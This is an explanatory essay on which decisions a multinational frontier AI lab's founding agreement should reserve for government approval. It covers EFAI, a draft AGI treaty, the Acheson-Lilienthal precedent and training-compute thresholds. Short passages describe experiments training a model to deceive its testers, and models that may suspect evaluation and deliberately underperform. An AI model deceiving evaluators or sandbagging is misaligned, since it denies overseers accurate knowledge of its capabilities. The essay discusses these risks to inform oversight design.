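# Which decisions of a multinational frontier AI lab should require government approval

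## What a multinational AI lab is and what it means to reserve a decision

A multinational frontier AI lab is a research organisation that several governments set up and fund together to build AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build, which the industry calls the "frontier". Seven European states announced a joint AI lab in December 2026, and there is at least one draft treaty for a larger one. Any such lab's founding agreement has to divide decisions between the people who run the lab and the governments that own it. Reserving a decision means that management may not carry it out until the member governments have approved it.

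Private companies already do the work a multinational lab would do, so following one of their models from start to finish is the easiest way to see which decisions arise.

### From the plan to the updates

Managers first decide how big the model should be, how many chips it will use and for how long, what data it will learn from, and what it should be good at. Chips and electricity have to be arranged far in advance, so a lab commits much of its money at this stage, well before it has a model to test.

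Researchers then run experiments. They mostly train small models to compare designs, because they expect what works at small scale to work at large scale too. Almost none of this work concerns a government, but a few experiments are hazardous in themselves. For instance, a team may train a model to deceive its testers to see whether the testers notice.

The training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. A model consists of an enormous set of numbers, its weights, which start out random. The computer feeds the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Further training then rewards the model for good answers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it, for example by removing its safeguards. Labs usually measure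 the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, such as multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP.

Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test whether the model behaves as intended and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The lab's safety policy sets out which risks they measure, at what level of risk the lab acts, and what it then does.

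If the tests go well, the lab may deploy the model internally, using it to write code or plan the next experiments. People outside the lab may never hear of this. In external deployment, the lab lets outsiders use the model, typically through an app, but keeps the weights, so it can withdraw the model the next day. Publishing the weights is different because nobody can recall the copies. After release, the lab updates the model by training it further, changing its safeguards or giving it new tools.

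In practice, these distinctions are less clear. Testers examine snapshots of a model while it is still training, and colleagues may use a snapshot for their own work before anyone has decided to release anything. An agreement that requires approval "before deployment" therefore has to define when deployment begins, because there is no obvious starting point in the work itself.

### The council, the director and the list

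The member governments vote in the council. The director heads the lab's management and decides everything that the agreement does not reserve. Joint ventures between companies use the same arrangement, usually called "reserved matters". The managers run the business but need the owners' consent to, for example, sell the factory or take on a large debt.

The director makes any decision that the agreement does not reserve for the council. If nobody thought to list the use of AI systems as researchers, the director decides on it, however much the governments turn out to care. The governments also set the budget and can dismiss the director, but these powers are blunt and often work only after the director has acted. When a decision is reserved, the director cannot take that particular action until the council has agreed to it.

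Each entry on the list needs a trigger, an observable fact that requires the director to bring a piece of work to the council. Where requiring consent would be excessive, the agreement can require notification instead, so the director tells the council and carries on.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The closest thing to a real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Founding private partners, including the German firm Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million hours a year on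 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for five years. This is equivalent to running about 11,400 GPUs continuously. If the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, as seems likely, companies are providing most of the cash and states are providing mostly computing time. The founders will then have to decide whether companies that contribute money should get a vote.

It is less clear how close to the frontier EFAI means to work. Its founders want projects that are too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university labs, and they talk of going beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as working on frontier models, with operations due to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* mentions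 it in one sentence, as a collaboration to foster new startups. The difference matters because a lab that trains very large models would constantly face the decisions that worry governments most, while a lab that mostly incubates ideas would rarely face them.

Very little is public about who decides what at EFAI. It is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form meant to make multi-country projects quicker and simpler to set up, according to the OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025). Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) mentions an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. No voting rule or division of powers between the states and the lab's management seems to have been published so far. The commitment to open science might already settle the large question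 of whether the lab will publish its weights, or it might cover only papers and code.

### Nine "major decisions" in a draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill has drawn up a list of important decisions for a different and much larger lab. It stands in the appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plain-English treaty modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. The body it would create is to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found it. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The major decisions are:

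1. Which lab gets the contract to develop AGI. The organisation would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.
2. Constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave. These should, for example, prevent an AI that is loyal to a single country or person.
3. When to deploy a model.
4. Whether to pass intellectual property, and with it the right to commercialise, to private companies.
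5. When to release a model's weights.
6. Whether to turn away a would-be member that is willing to invest and to keep the rules.
7. Whether a non-member is "in good standing", the status on which its benefits depend.
8. Amendments to the treaty.
9. Enforcement of the organisation's agreements.

Votes are allocated by equity. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and, according to the note's main text, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. All other decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone.

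The condition about founding members is missing from the treaty text in the appendix, and it may be the decisive one. Companies can buy into the 23% of equity set aside for later investors, but they get no votes. If companies bought all of it, and the two-thirds threshold counted only votes that can be cast, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision by itself.

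MacAskill's draft separates government votes that need a supermajority from those that need a simple majority. Unlike a list of reserved decisions, it does not specify what the contracted company may decide by itself. In practice the company would decide a great deal, since nine governments will not meet to vote on a choice of training data.

Much of the list of major decisions would suit any treaty organisation with shareholders. Only the entries on the model spec, deployment and the weights are specific to AI. The list omits several of the largest choices in building AI, including whether to start one of the project's own training runs. MacAskill wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The draft does require approval for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but that rule applies to the members' own training. The list may also omit internal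 deployment, since the entry on deployment could refer only to release.

Automated research is the most surprising omission from the list, because it is so prominent in the rest of the note. MacAskill thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, is a serious possibility, and he counts the ability to slow down or pause during it among the main benefits of a joint project. But the list includes neither the decision to hand research over to AI systems nor the decision to pause, so the American majority would make both. Outvoted founders would have only a crude substitute for a vote, which is to shut down the project's data centres. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches there, as a guard against an American takeover of the project.

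Military use is not listed either. The organisation's stated aims include preventing "destructive or destabilising applications", but giving a model to an armed force requires no vote, unless that too counts as deployment.

Some of these gaps may be accidental. The list opens with "include", so the members could treat other decisions as major, though the draft has no procedure for settling disputes about which ones are. MacAskill also has a political reason for leaving most decisions to a simple majority, since this makes the project quicker and more acceptable to the United States. That reason is fair where one member could plausibly proceed alone, but it is much weaker for a lab of roughly equal partners.

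### Governments or experts

MacAskill would have governments make deployment decisions. Those decisions could instead go to people who can interpret the test results. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that argues for a pooled European lab in *CERN for AI*, partly takes this approach. Its *Frontier AI initiative*, a comment on an earlier Franco-German plan for a non-profit frontier lab, recommends mixing technical and political members on the board and the committees below it. It also recommends moving away from decisions by consensus, citing earlier European ventures as a warning.

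One way to act on that advice would be to have a board of experts decide on scaling (how large the next models may be) and deployment. The member states would appoint the board's members and could overrule its decisions. The advantage is that specialists could judge factual questions, such as whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, without first circulating the evidence to ministries. But deployment also raises questions that no test can answer, such as which countries get access first, and experts have no better claim to decide those than anyone else.

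The board's authority then depends on how hard it is to overrule. If any single state can refer a ruling to the council, the experts are in effect advisers. If overruling the board takes a two-thirds vote, the governments have handed most of these decisions to it. In either case, the drafters still need a list of which decisions go to the board and which stay with the director.

### The example lab

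For the calculations, suppose ten states found a lab with 100,000 AI chips and a council that meets four times a year. This size is realistic for a public project. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the European Union wants seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The lab would have 876 million chip-hours a year, nearly nine times what the participating states plan to give EFAI.

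Suppose also that each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure. Together the chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so a training run that uses all of them for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A request for approval that just misses a council meeting waits about 91 days for the next one, nearly as long as the run.

The founding agreement might reserve "major training runs" for the council. The director starts hundreds of runs a year, most of them tiny. The director and a suspicious member government could disagree in good faith about whether "major" covers a run that uses a tenth of the chips for a month, ten smaller runs whose results the researchers then combine, or further training that takes little compute but makes a finished model much better at breaking into computers. The drafters therefore have to decide which decisions should go to the council and what observable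 fact should send them there.

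## Five tests for whether a decision needs government approval

Drafters can put five questions to any decision that might go on the list:

1. Irreversibility: would the lab be unable to undo it?
2. Power: does it shift power or security between the members, or between the members and everyone else?
3. Values: does it turn on risks and values that governments answer for, more than on technical judgement?
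4. Rarity: does it come up seldom enough for a council to examine each case?
5. Visibility: does some observable fact show beforehand that the decision has arrived?

A decision should need government approval only if it raises concerns about irreversibility, power or values. Otherwise it should go to the director, even if it is rare and easy to see coming, like the choice of the lab's name. Rarity and visibility determine only whether a vote would work, so a grave decision that is frequent or hard to spot still needs government approval, but with a better trigger for the vote.

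### Reasons to reserve a decision

If the director makes a bad decision that the lab can undo, the governments can have it undone and replace the director. Neither step retrieves weights that are already on the internet. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that control over an AI company's irreversible decisions exists only if someone can stop them beforehand. The test can't be applied too literally, since even using electricity is irreversible. A decision meets it if the members would still face serious consequences after they had changed their minds.

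Whether a decision can be reversed can also determine how large a majority it needs. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs a board of experts for a hypothetical project run by the US government. She suggests a simple majority for reversible decisions, such as adopting a new way of testing models, and a supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible, such as starting to use a newly trained model inside the project.

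Under the power test, a decision that makes some members stronger than others needs government approval, because a director who works for all the members cannot fairly make it. Some of these decisions look routine. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a shared lab to keep the two countries level. The countries would share its models and split the computing power for running them roughly equally. A country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies, so the yearly allocation of chips in such a lab is a security decision.

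Under the values test, experts measure a risk, and governments, which answer to the public, decide how much of it to accept in return for benefits such as better medicine. Hastings-Woodhouse traces this distinction to a 1983 US National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals. She would limit her board to technical safety as far as possible, but she admits there is no clear line between safety and strategy.

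Economic theory only partly supports the values test. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2007) models officials as wanting to look competent to their peers, and politicians as wanting enough votes to keep office. Officials do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort. A companion paper finds that politicians do better when a policy has to compensate the people who lose from it. But when a task only divides a fixed benefit among groups, voters may prefer an official with instructions to be fair, while politicians will want to keep the task because they can build coalitions by granting favours. The values test is therefore better at identifying decisions that governments may legitimately make than decisions they will make well.

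Many governments already say these questions are theirs to decide. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing before release. They also suggested an international body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Germany, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but France, which later founded EFAI with them, did not. Members of the same council may therefore disagree about how much it should decide.

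### What a council can examine

If the example lab started 400 training runs a year and the council had to approve them all, the council would have 100 requests to review at each quarterly meeting. In an eight-hour session, it would have less than five minutes for each.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would see far fewer, because she leaves out the small runs researchers use to tune settings or find bugs. Staff would have to show the board that it was safe to proceed at three points for each large model: before the main training, after it, and before internal use. They would have to do so again whenever the model got access to new systems, data or computing power. Five large models a year would require 15 fixed approvals, or about four per meeting, which is demanding but possible. Requests for extra access could easily outnumber them.

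The wording of a trigger matters as much as the number of requests. "Copying the weights to a computer outside the lab" passes as a trigger, but "research that could endanger a member" fails because the director and a government would read it differently.

### How the Acheson-Lilienthal report drew its line

In 1946 five consultants to the US State Department faced a similar problem when they considered which nuclear activities an international authority should reserve for itself. They gave their answer in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

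They rejected a total monopoly, which they thought would be "hard to live under" and would reduce support for the scheme. The authority would take over only activities that helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough explosive of the right quality, and building the weapon. The list of dangerous activities therefore contained uranium mining and refining, enrichment, running the reactors and plants that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and private institutions could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also operate power stations under light supervision, using fuel unsuited to bombs.

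The consultants based the line on physical facts:

- Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so every route to a bomb starts with it.
- A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, and a laboratory with far less poses little danger.
- Adding certain isotopes to the material, which they called denaturing, spoils it for bombs but leaves it usable as fuel.
- A small reactor can run at too low a power to make a militarily useful quantity.

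None of these facts depends on anyone's intentions. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each mine is for. But if only the authority may mine it, any other mine is a "red light" as soon as it opens, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it. For an AI lab, "giving a model to a defence ministry" is likewise a better trigger than "military use", because nobody has to work out what the model is for.

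The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, in either direction. Someone might find an easier way to reverse denaturing, or to enrich uranium without the enormous plants then required. They thought the authority should do its own research, even on explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of such changes.

The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and one of its facts soon needed clarifying. On 9 April, in the Department of State's release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists, two of whom had helped write the report, stressed that denaturing could not remove the danger by itself. A country could probably build plants to reverse it and process enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years, and might need only months if it already had the plants. The scientists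 pointed out that the report had never claimed otherwise, but the public had evidently taken "safe" to mean more than it did in the report.

The report is a limited precedent. Governments never created the authority, so its list was never tested. That list also divided work between an international body and individual countries, whereas a lab's list divides it between a council and a director. Barnard and colleagues did ask which issues should go to the member nations, which to a United Nations organ and which to the authority's own administrators, but they left the answer to whoever wrote the charter.

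AI also doesn't depend on a single raw material the way atomic energy depends on uranium. The consultants remarked that their problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Computing power is the nearest equivalent, but a more efficient training method can change how much of it should trigger approval, even if no one buys another chip. A founding agreement should therefore let the council adjust its triggers without amending the treaty.

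### Grave decisions that are hard to spot

Automated research is the hardest case for the five tests. Handing research to AI systems may be difficult to reverse, could give whoever controls the lab a large lead, and raises the risks that most worry governments. But it happens gradually, as researchers let a model write code, then suggest experiments, then run them, so there is no single moment when the lab automates research.

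If drafters left a decision off the list because it was hard to define, the list would contain whatever was easiest to define. They can instead require government approval for a step that leaves evidence, such as letting a model start large training runs without a person's sign-off. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar, with a board that approves specified research uses of a model.

When grave decisions are frequent or urgent, the council can act after they are made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lets a technical body change the limits on AI work quickly, subject to a veto by any member of an executive council. This works for changes that the body can reverse, but not for publishing a model's weights, because a later veto could not undo the release.

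### The case against a long list

Each decision on the list delays work until the next council meeting, while competitors carry on. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project. He worries that it could make the project fall behind or make it incompetent, and he thinks incompetence could lead to AI systems taking over.

Governments can also trade their votes for unrelated benefits. Suppose a training run needs seven votes out of ten and has six. A seventh government may have no opinion about the run but want to host the next data centre, so it could offer its vote in exchange. Each kind of technical work added to the approval list gives members more chances to bargain this way.

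A council that gets too many requests will also stop reading them. Approving requests unread may be worse than having no vote, because the director can later say that the governments agreed.

Supporters of a short list can point to ITER, the fusion reactor that seven members are building in France. An outside review in 2013 warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. That December, the director-general asked the council for more authority and flexibility in his slides (ITER, 2013). His successor took the job on condition that he had full authority over the whole project, as he explained in *Pull together for fusion*.

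This is decent evidence that a joint project needs a strong director. It is weaker evidence against council approvals, since much of the trouble was between the central organisation and the members' separate agencies. Around the same time, the council approved a highly technical change to the material of a component called the divertor, and ITER expected the change to save money. A council can manage a few large decisions of this kind, each about a single component.

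### Bostrom's alternative: leave it to companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments should run such a project at all. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, with investors around the world, including foreign governments, free to buy shares. This plan would rely on corporate and property law, which already exist and are well tested. Influential foreigners who own shares would have a reason to protect the arrangement. A jointly run lab would be slow to set up, need huge public funding, and struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries.

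His argument about speed is the most relevant to which decisions should need approval. He expects traditional regulation to fall behind if AI advances very quickly, and he compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field using their judgement.

Governments let commanders run campaigns but usually keep the decision to go to war. This comparison supports requiring approval for a short list of a lab's decisions better than it supports requiring none. Some of a lab's actions also bind every member permanently, and shares give members little protection against them. In Bostrom's model, the host government can block a release beforehand. Other governments can vote their shares, regulate at home, lobby the host, perhaps sue, invoke any agreements they have made and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. But a minority shareholder can be outvoted,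 and domestic regulation cannot recall published weights.

Bostrom allows for additional international agreements, and even for a technical arrangement that would let several countries jointly halt the data centres. His arguments are strong against a council that supervises research, but they give little reason to oppose one that votes on a handful of irrevocable acts.

### What a short list can hide

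The opposite worry is that a short list gives governments a say only after the lab has made the important choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, staff have chosen which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. When the request reaches the council, the lab has spent the money, and the evidence is limited to what staff decided to measure.

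This objection is serious, but hundreds of votes would not answer it, for the reasons above. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose that, before anyone acts on a consequential decision, the lab record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The council can also approve the rules that govern many small decisions, such as which tests a model must pass, and let the director apply them. Voting on the rules once a year would probably give governments more influence than voting on fifty individual cases.

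### The tests applied

The table gives a first answer for each of eleven decisions. The learning rate, in the last row, sets how much the model's weights change at each adjustment.

| Decision | Hard to undo? | Shifts power? | Risks and values? | Rare? | Visible beforehand? | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserve |
| Giving a member its own copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserve |
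| Supplying a model to an armed force | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserve |
| Dividing computing time between members | No | Yes | Yes | If yearly | Yes | Reserve |
| Loosening the safety policy | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserve |
| Releasing a model to the public | Partly | Yes | Yes | New models only | Yes | Reserve new models, leave updates |
| Letting AI systems run research | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No | Barely | Reserve specific permissions |
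| Starting the lab's largest training run yet | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Reserve above a high threshold |
| Training a model to deceive its testers | Usually not | No | Partly | Fairly | Yes | Expert review, tell the council |
| Hiring a team leader | No | No | No | No | Yes | Director |
| Changing a learning rate | No | No | No | No | Yes | Director |

Of the two decisions at the bottom, hiring is more likely to end up on an actual approval list, because governments like to divide senior posts among themselves. They should leave it off, since they already choose the director.

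The largest training run is the most borderline case. A vote is harder to justify because the director can stop the run on any day, and a model that nobody has used has not yet harmed anyone. However, the run uses much of the members' money and leaves behind weights that someone could steal. Whether these reasons justify a vote depends heavily on where the agreement sets the threshold.

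## Training runs: where to set the threshold

The agreement has to state how large a training run must be before it needs a vote, and how to measure its size in a way that both the director and a sceptical government would accept. Most laws and proposals use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which some duty applies. This is practical because a lab has to reserve chips before a run starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use, even though nobody knows yet exactly what the model will be able to do.

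### Estimating a run's compute

There are two common ways to make the estimate, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. One starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

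The formula assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, but many large models use only a small share. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion weights per token, the same training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-twentieth as much. A request to the council that gave only the total number of parameters would be badly misleading. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, also discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex designs.

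In the other method, the lab multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. In its worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that the chip reaches half of it.

The round figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second assumed so far for the example lab's chips is therefore an H100's peak speed, which is too high for H100s in real use. A more cautious figure is 4 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, the lab's 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a 100-day run on all of them comes to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 8.6 × 10²⁶. Training the trillion-parameter model on all of them would take 35 days. If the lab had newer chips that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, every count below would be two and a half times as high.

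The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the estimate, which matters near a threshold. A run that the lab reports at 8 × 10²⁵ could actually use 1.04 × 10²⁶. A founding agreement can avoid disputes over this error by applying its threshold to the top of the estimated range. It should also require the director to return to the council if the compute used so far exceeds the estimate.

### The thresholds now in use or on offer

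The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

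California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model. A company that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can continue training. Legislators can reasonably set a low threshold when crossing it leads only to a notice and some paperwork. That reasoning does not apply to an agreement that requires a government vote at the same threshold.

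Two draft treaties do require permission. Forethought's sets a 10²⁷ FLOP threshold for members' own runs, with oversight to check that the new model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far stricter and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its training code and a compute estimate to an international agency before starting, and the agency can refuse. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The annotations describe these limits as best guesses. The limits suit a treaty meant to stop the advance towards superintelligence, but a frontier lab could not operate under them.

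The example lab can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. EFAI would be able to perform about a ninth of that. The 100 million GPU-hours a year that Élysée describes as planned come to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same speed. Dividing each total by a threshold gives the largest number of runs per year that could reach that threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who uses it | What happens above it | Example lab, runs a year | EFAI, runs a year |
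|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Ban | 1,261 | 144 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notice and safety duties | 126 | 14 |
| 10²⁶ | California | Publication and incident reports | 12 | 1 |
| 10²⁷ | Forethought, for members' own runs | Approval and oversight | 1 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every chip spends the whole year on runs of exactly the threshold size. Real labs use much of their compute for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a minority going to the final training runs of released models. If the example lab used a fifth of its compute for final runs, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover at most 25 of them a year, 10²⁶ at most two, and 10²⁷ none.

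The council should ask for the actual division of compute every year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements that the company now reports and plans to let outside evaluators monitor. At a lab with reserved decisions, the figure could also help the council notice if the director were calling large runs "experiments" to avoid votes, because the share of compute going to experiments would rise.

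On these numbers, 10²⁶ is the most workable of the four thresholds for the example lab. It covers any run that uses all the lab's chips for 29 days or more. A run of 10²⁷ would use them all for 289 days, which no director is likely to propose.

A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use more than eight months of EFAI's entire compute allotment, and five years of the allotment would not reach 10²⁷. If the governments are worried about danger, the same threshold should still apply to every lab, because a model is no more dangerous when a small lab makes it. If they are worried about their money, a share of the lab's compute for the year is a better trigger than a fixed number of FLOP. A quarter of the year's compute would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at EFAI and 3.2 × 10²⁶ at the example lab.

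### What a compute threshold misses, and how to count it

If improvements in training methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years will produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A fixed threshold will then be nine times looser, without a vote to change it. Forethought's draft lets the organisation change its threshold for this reason. A more automatic solution is to count effective compute, which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a fixed date. Staff can measure the gain by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same accuracy. Gains on small models do not always carry over to large ones, and the director's own staff would be doing the measuring, so outside engineers should be able to repeat the measurements.

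A rule that counts only the compute used to change the weights can miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning after the main training. In this stage, the model attempts a task many times, and the lab adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that worked. Producing attempts takes about 2 operations per weight per token. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the lab trains it on the best trillion. Producing the attempts takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10²⁴, so the rule would miss more than three quarters of the total.

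The agreement should therefore count every attempt, including those the lab discards. The European Commission already applies this rule to synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. That is reasonable while reward models are small, but an agreement should probably count this compute if they grow as large as the model they help train.

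A lab can also split one run into several to stay below the threshold. It might stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, call the result a finished model, and start a "new" run from its weights. To prevent this, a run that starts from existing weights should also count the compute used to produce them. A model made by merging others should count the compute used for all of them, with any shared training counted only once. If two teams start from the same 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, use another 10²⁵ FLOP each, and merge the results, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, not 1.8 × 10²⁶.

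This rule needs a limit, or every small correction to a large model would go to the council. After an approval, the director could continue training until the additional compute reached a set share of the original. Under EU law, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

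A threshold of a third is too high here. For the trillion-parameter model it would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the whole reinforcement learning programme described above would go ahead without a vote. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets its limit for later training at a tenth of its main limit. A threshold of a tenth would cover that programme but not routine updates.

In distillation, a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can come close to the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the large model. Within one lab this is mostly harmless, since the council will already have voted on the large model. But the lab might distil a model that the council has not voted on, such as one whose weights another company has published.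 In that case the large model's training compute should count too, using an outside estimate if its maker has not disclosed the figure.

Run-time compute is the one gap that no method of counting training compute can close. With the same weights, a model may solve a problem in an hour that it fails to solve in a minute. Run-time compute should count towards the training total only when its output becomes training data. To cover other run-time compute, the agreement can require staff to test each model with the most run-time compute anyone is expected to give it, and to repeat the tests before that amount grows, say, tenfold.

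A founding agreement should not count evaluations toward the threshold, or experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. The Commission excludes both, and counting evaluations would give the director a reason to run fewer of them. Limits on which experiments the lab may run need a separate rule.

Drafters also have to define what counts as one operation, because chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and calculations with shorter numbers are faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* converts operations to a 16-bit standard and then uses the higher of the converted and unconverted totals. Either method works, as long as the agreement specifies which one applies.

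### Triggers based on what the model can do

Governments care about FLOP only as a sign of what a model can do, so a capability threshold seems the more sensible trigger. European law uses one. The test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but the European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe. A council should also judge capability separately from safeguards. Otherwise the director could avoid a vote by promising good safeguards, which are what the council ought to examine.

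Before a run starts, the only evidence about the model is a forecast. Researchers train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, measure how the error falls, and extend the curve to the planned size. This predicts the average error on text well, but it is less reliable for particular skills, because a model may fail at a task at every small size and then succeed at a large one. A forecast can therefore justify holding a council vote on a run, but a reassuring forecast is weak grounds for skipping the vote.

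During a training run, staff can test checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that the lab saves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let the agency request checkpoints and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. An early checkpoint has not yet had the reinforcement learning that makes a model useful, so simple tests understate what the finished model will be able to do. Before testing each checkpoint, staff need time and chips to give it a short version of that training.

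Evaluators also need the model to behave normally during testing, which has become harder to assume. Recent models sometimes write during an evaluation that they suspect it is a test. A model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. If it also had a reason to seem weak, it could deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

Voicing a suspicion does not prove that a model did either. But because it might have, testers learn less from its failure to break into a test network than they would from the failure of a model that suspected nothing. If it does break in, it can break into networks, whatever it suspected. Crossing a capability threshold should therefore be enough to require a vote, but staying below one should not cancel a vote that the compute threshold requires.

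### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity, a measure between compute and capability (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later called for similar safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

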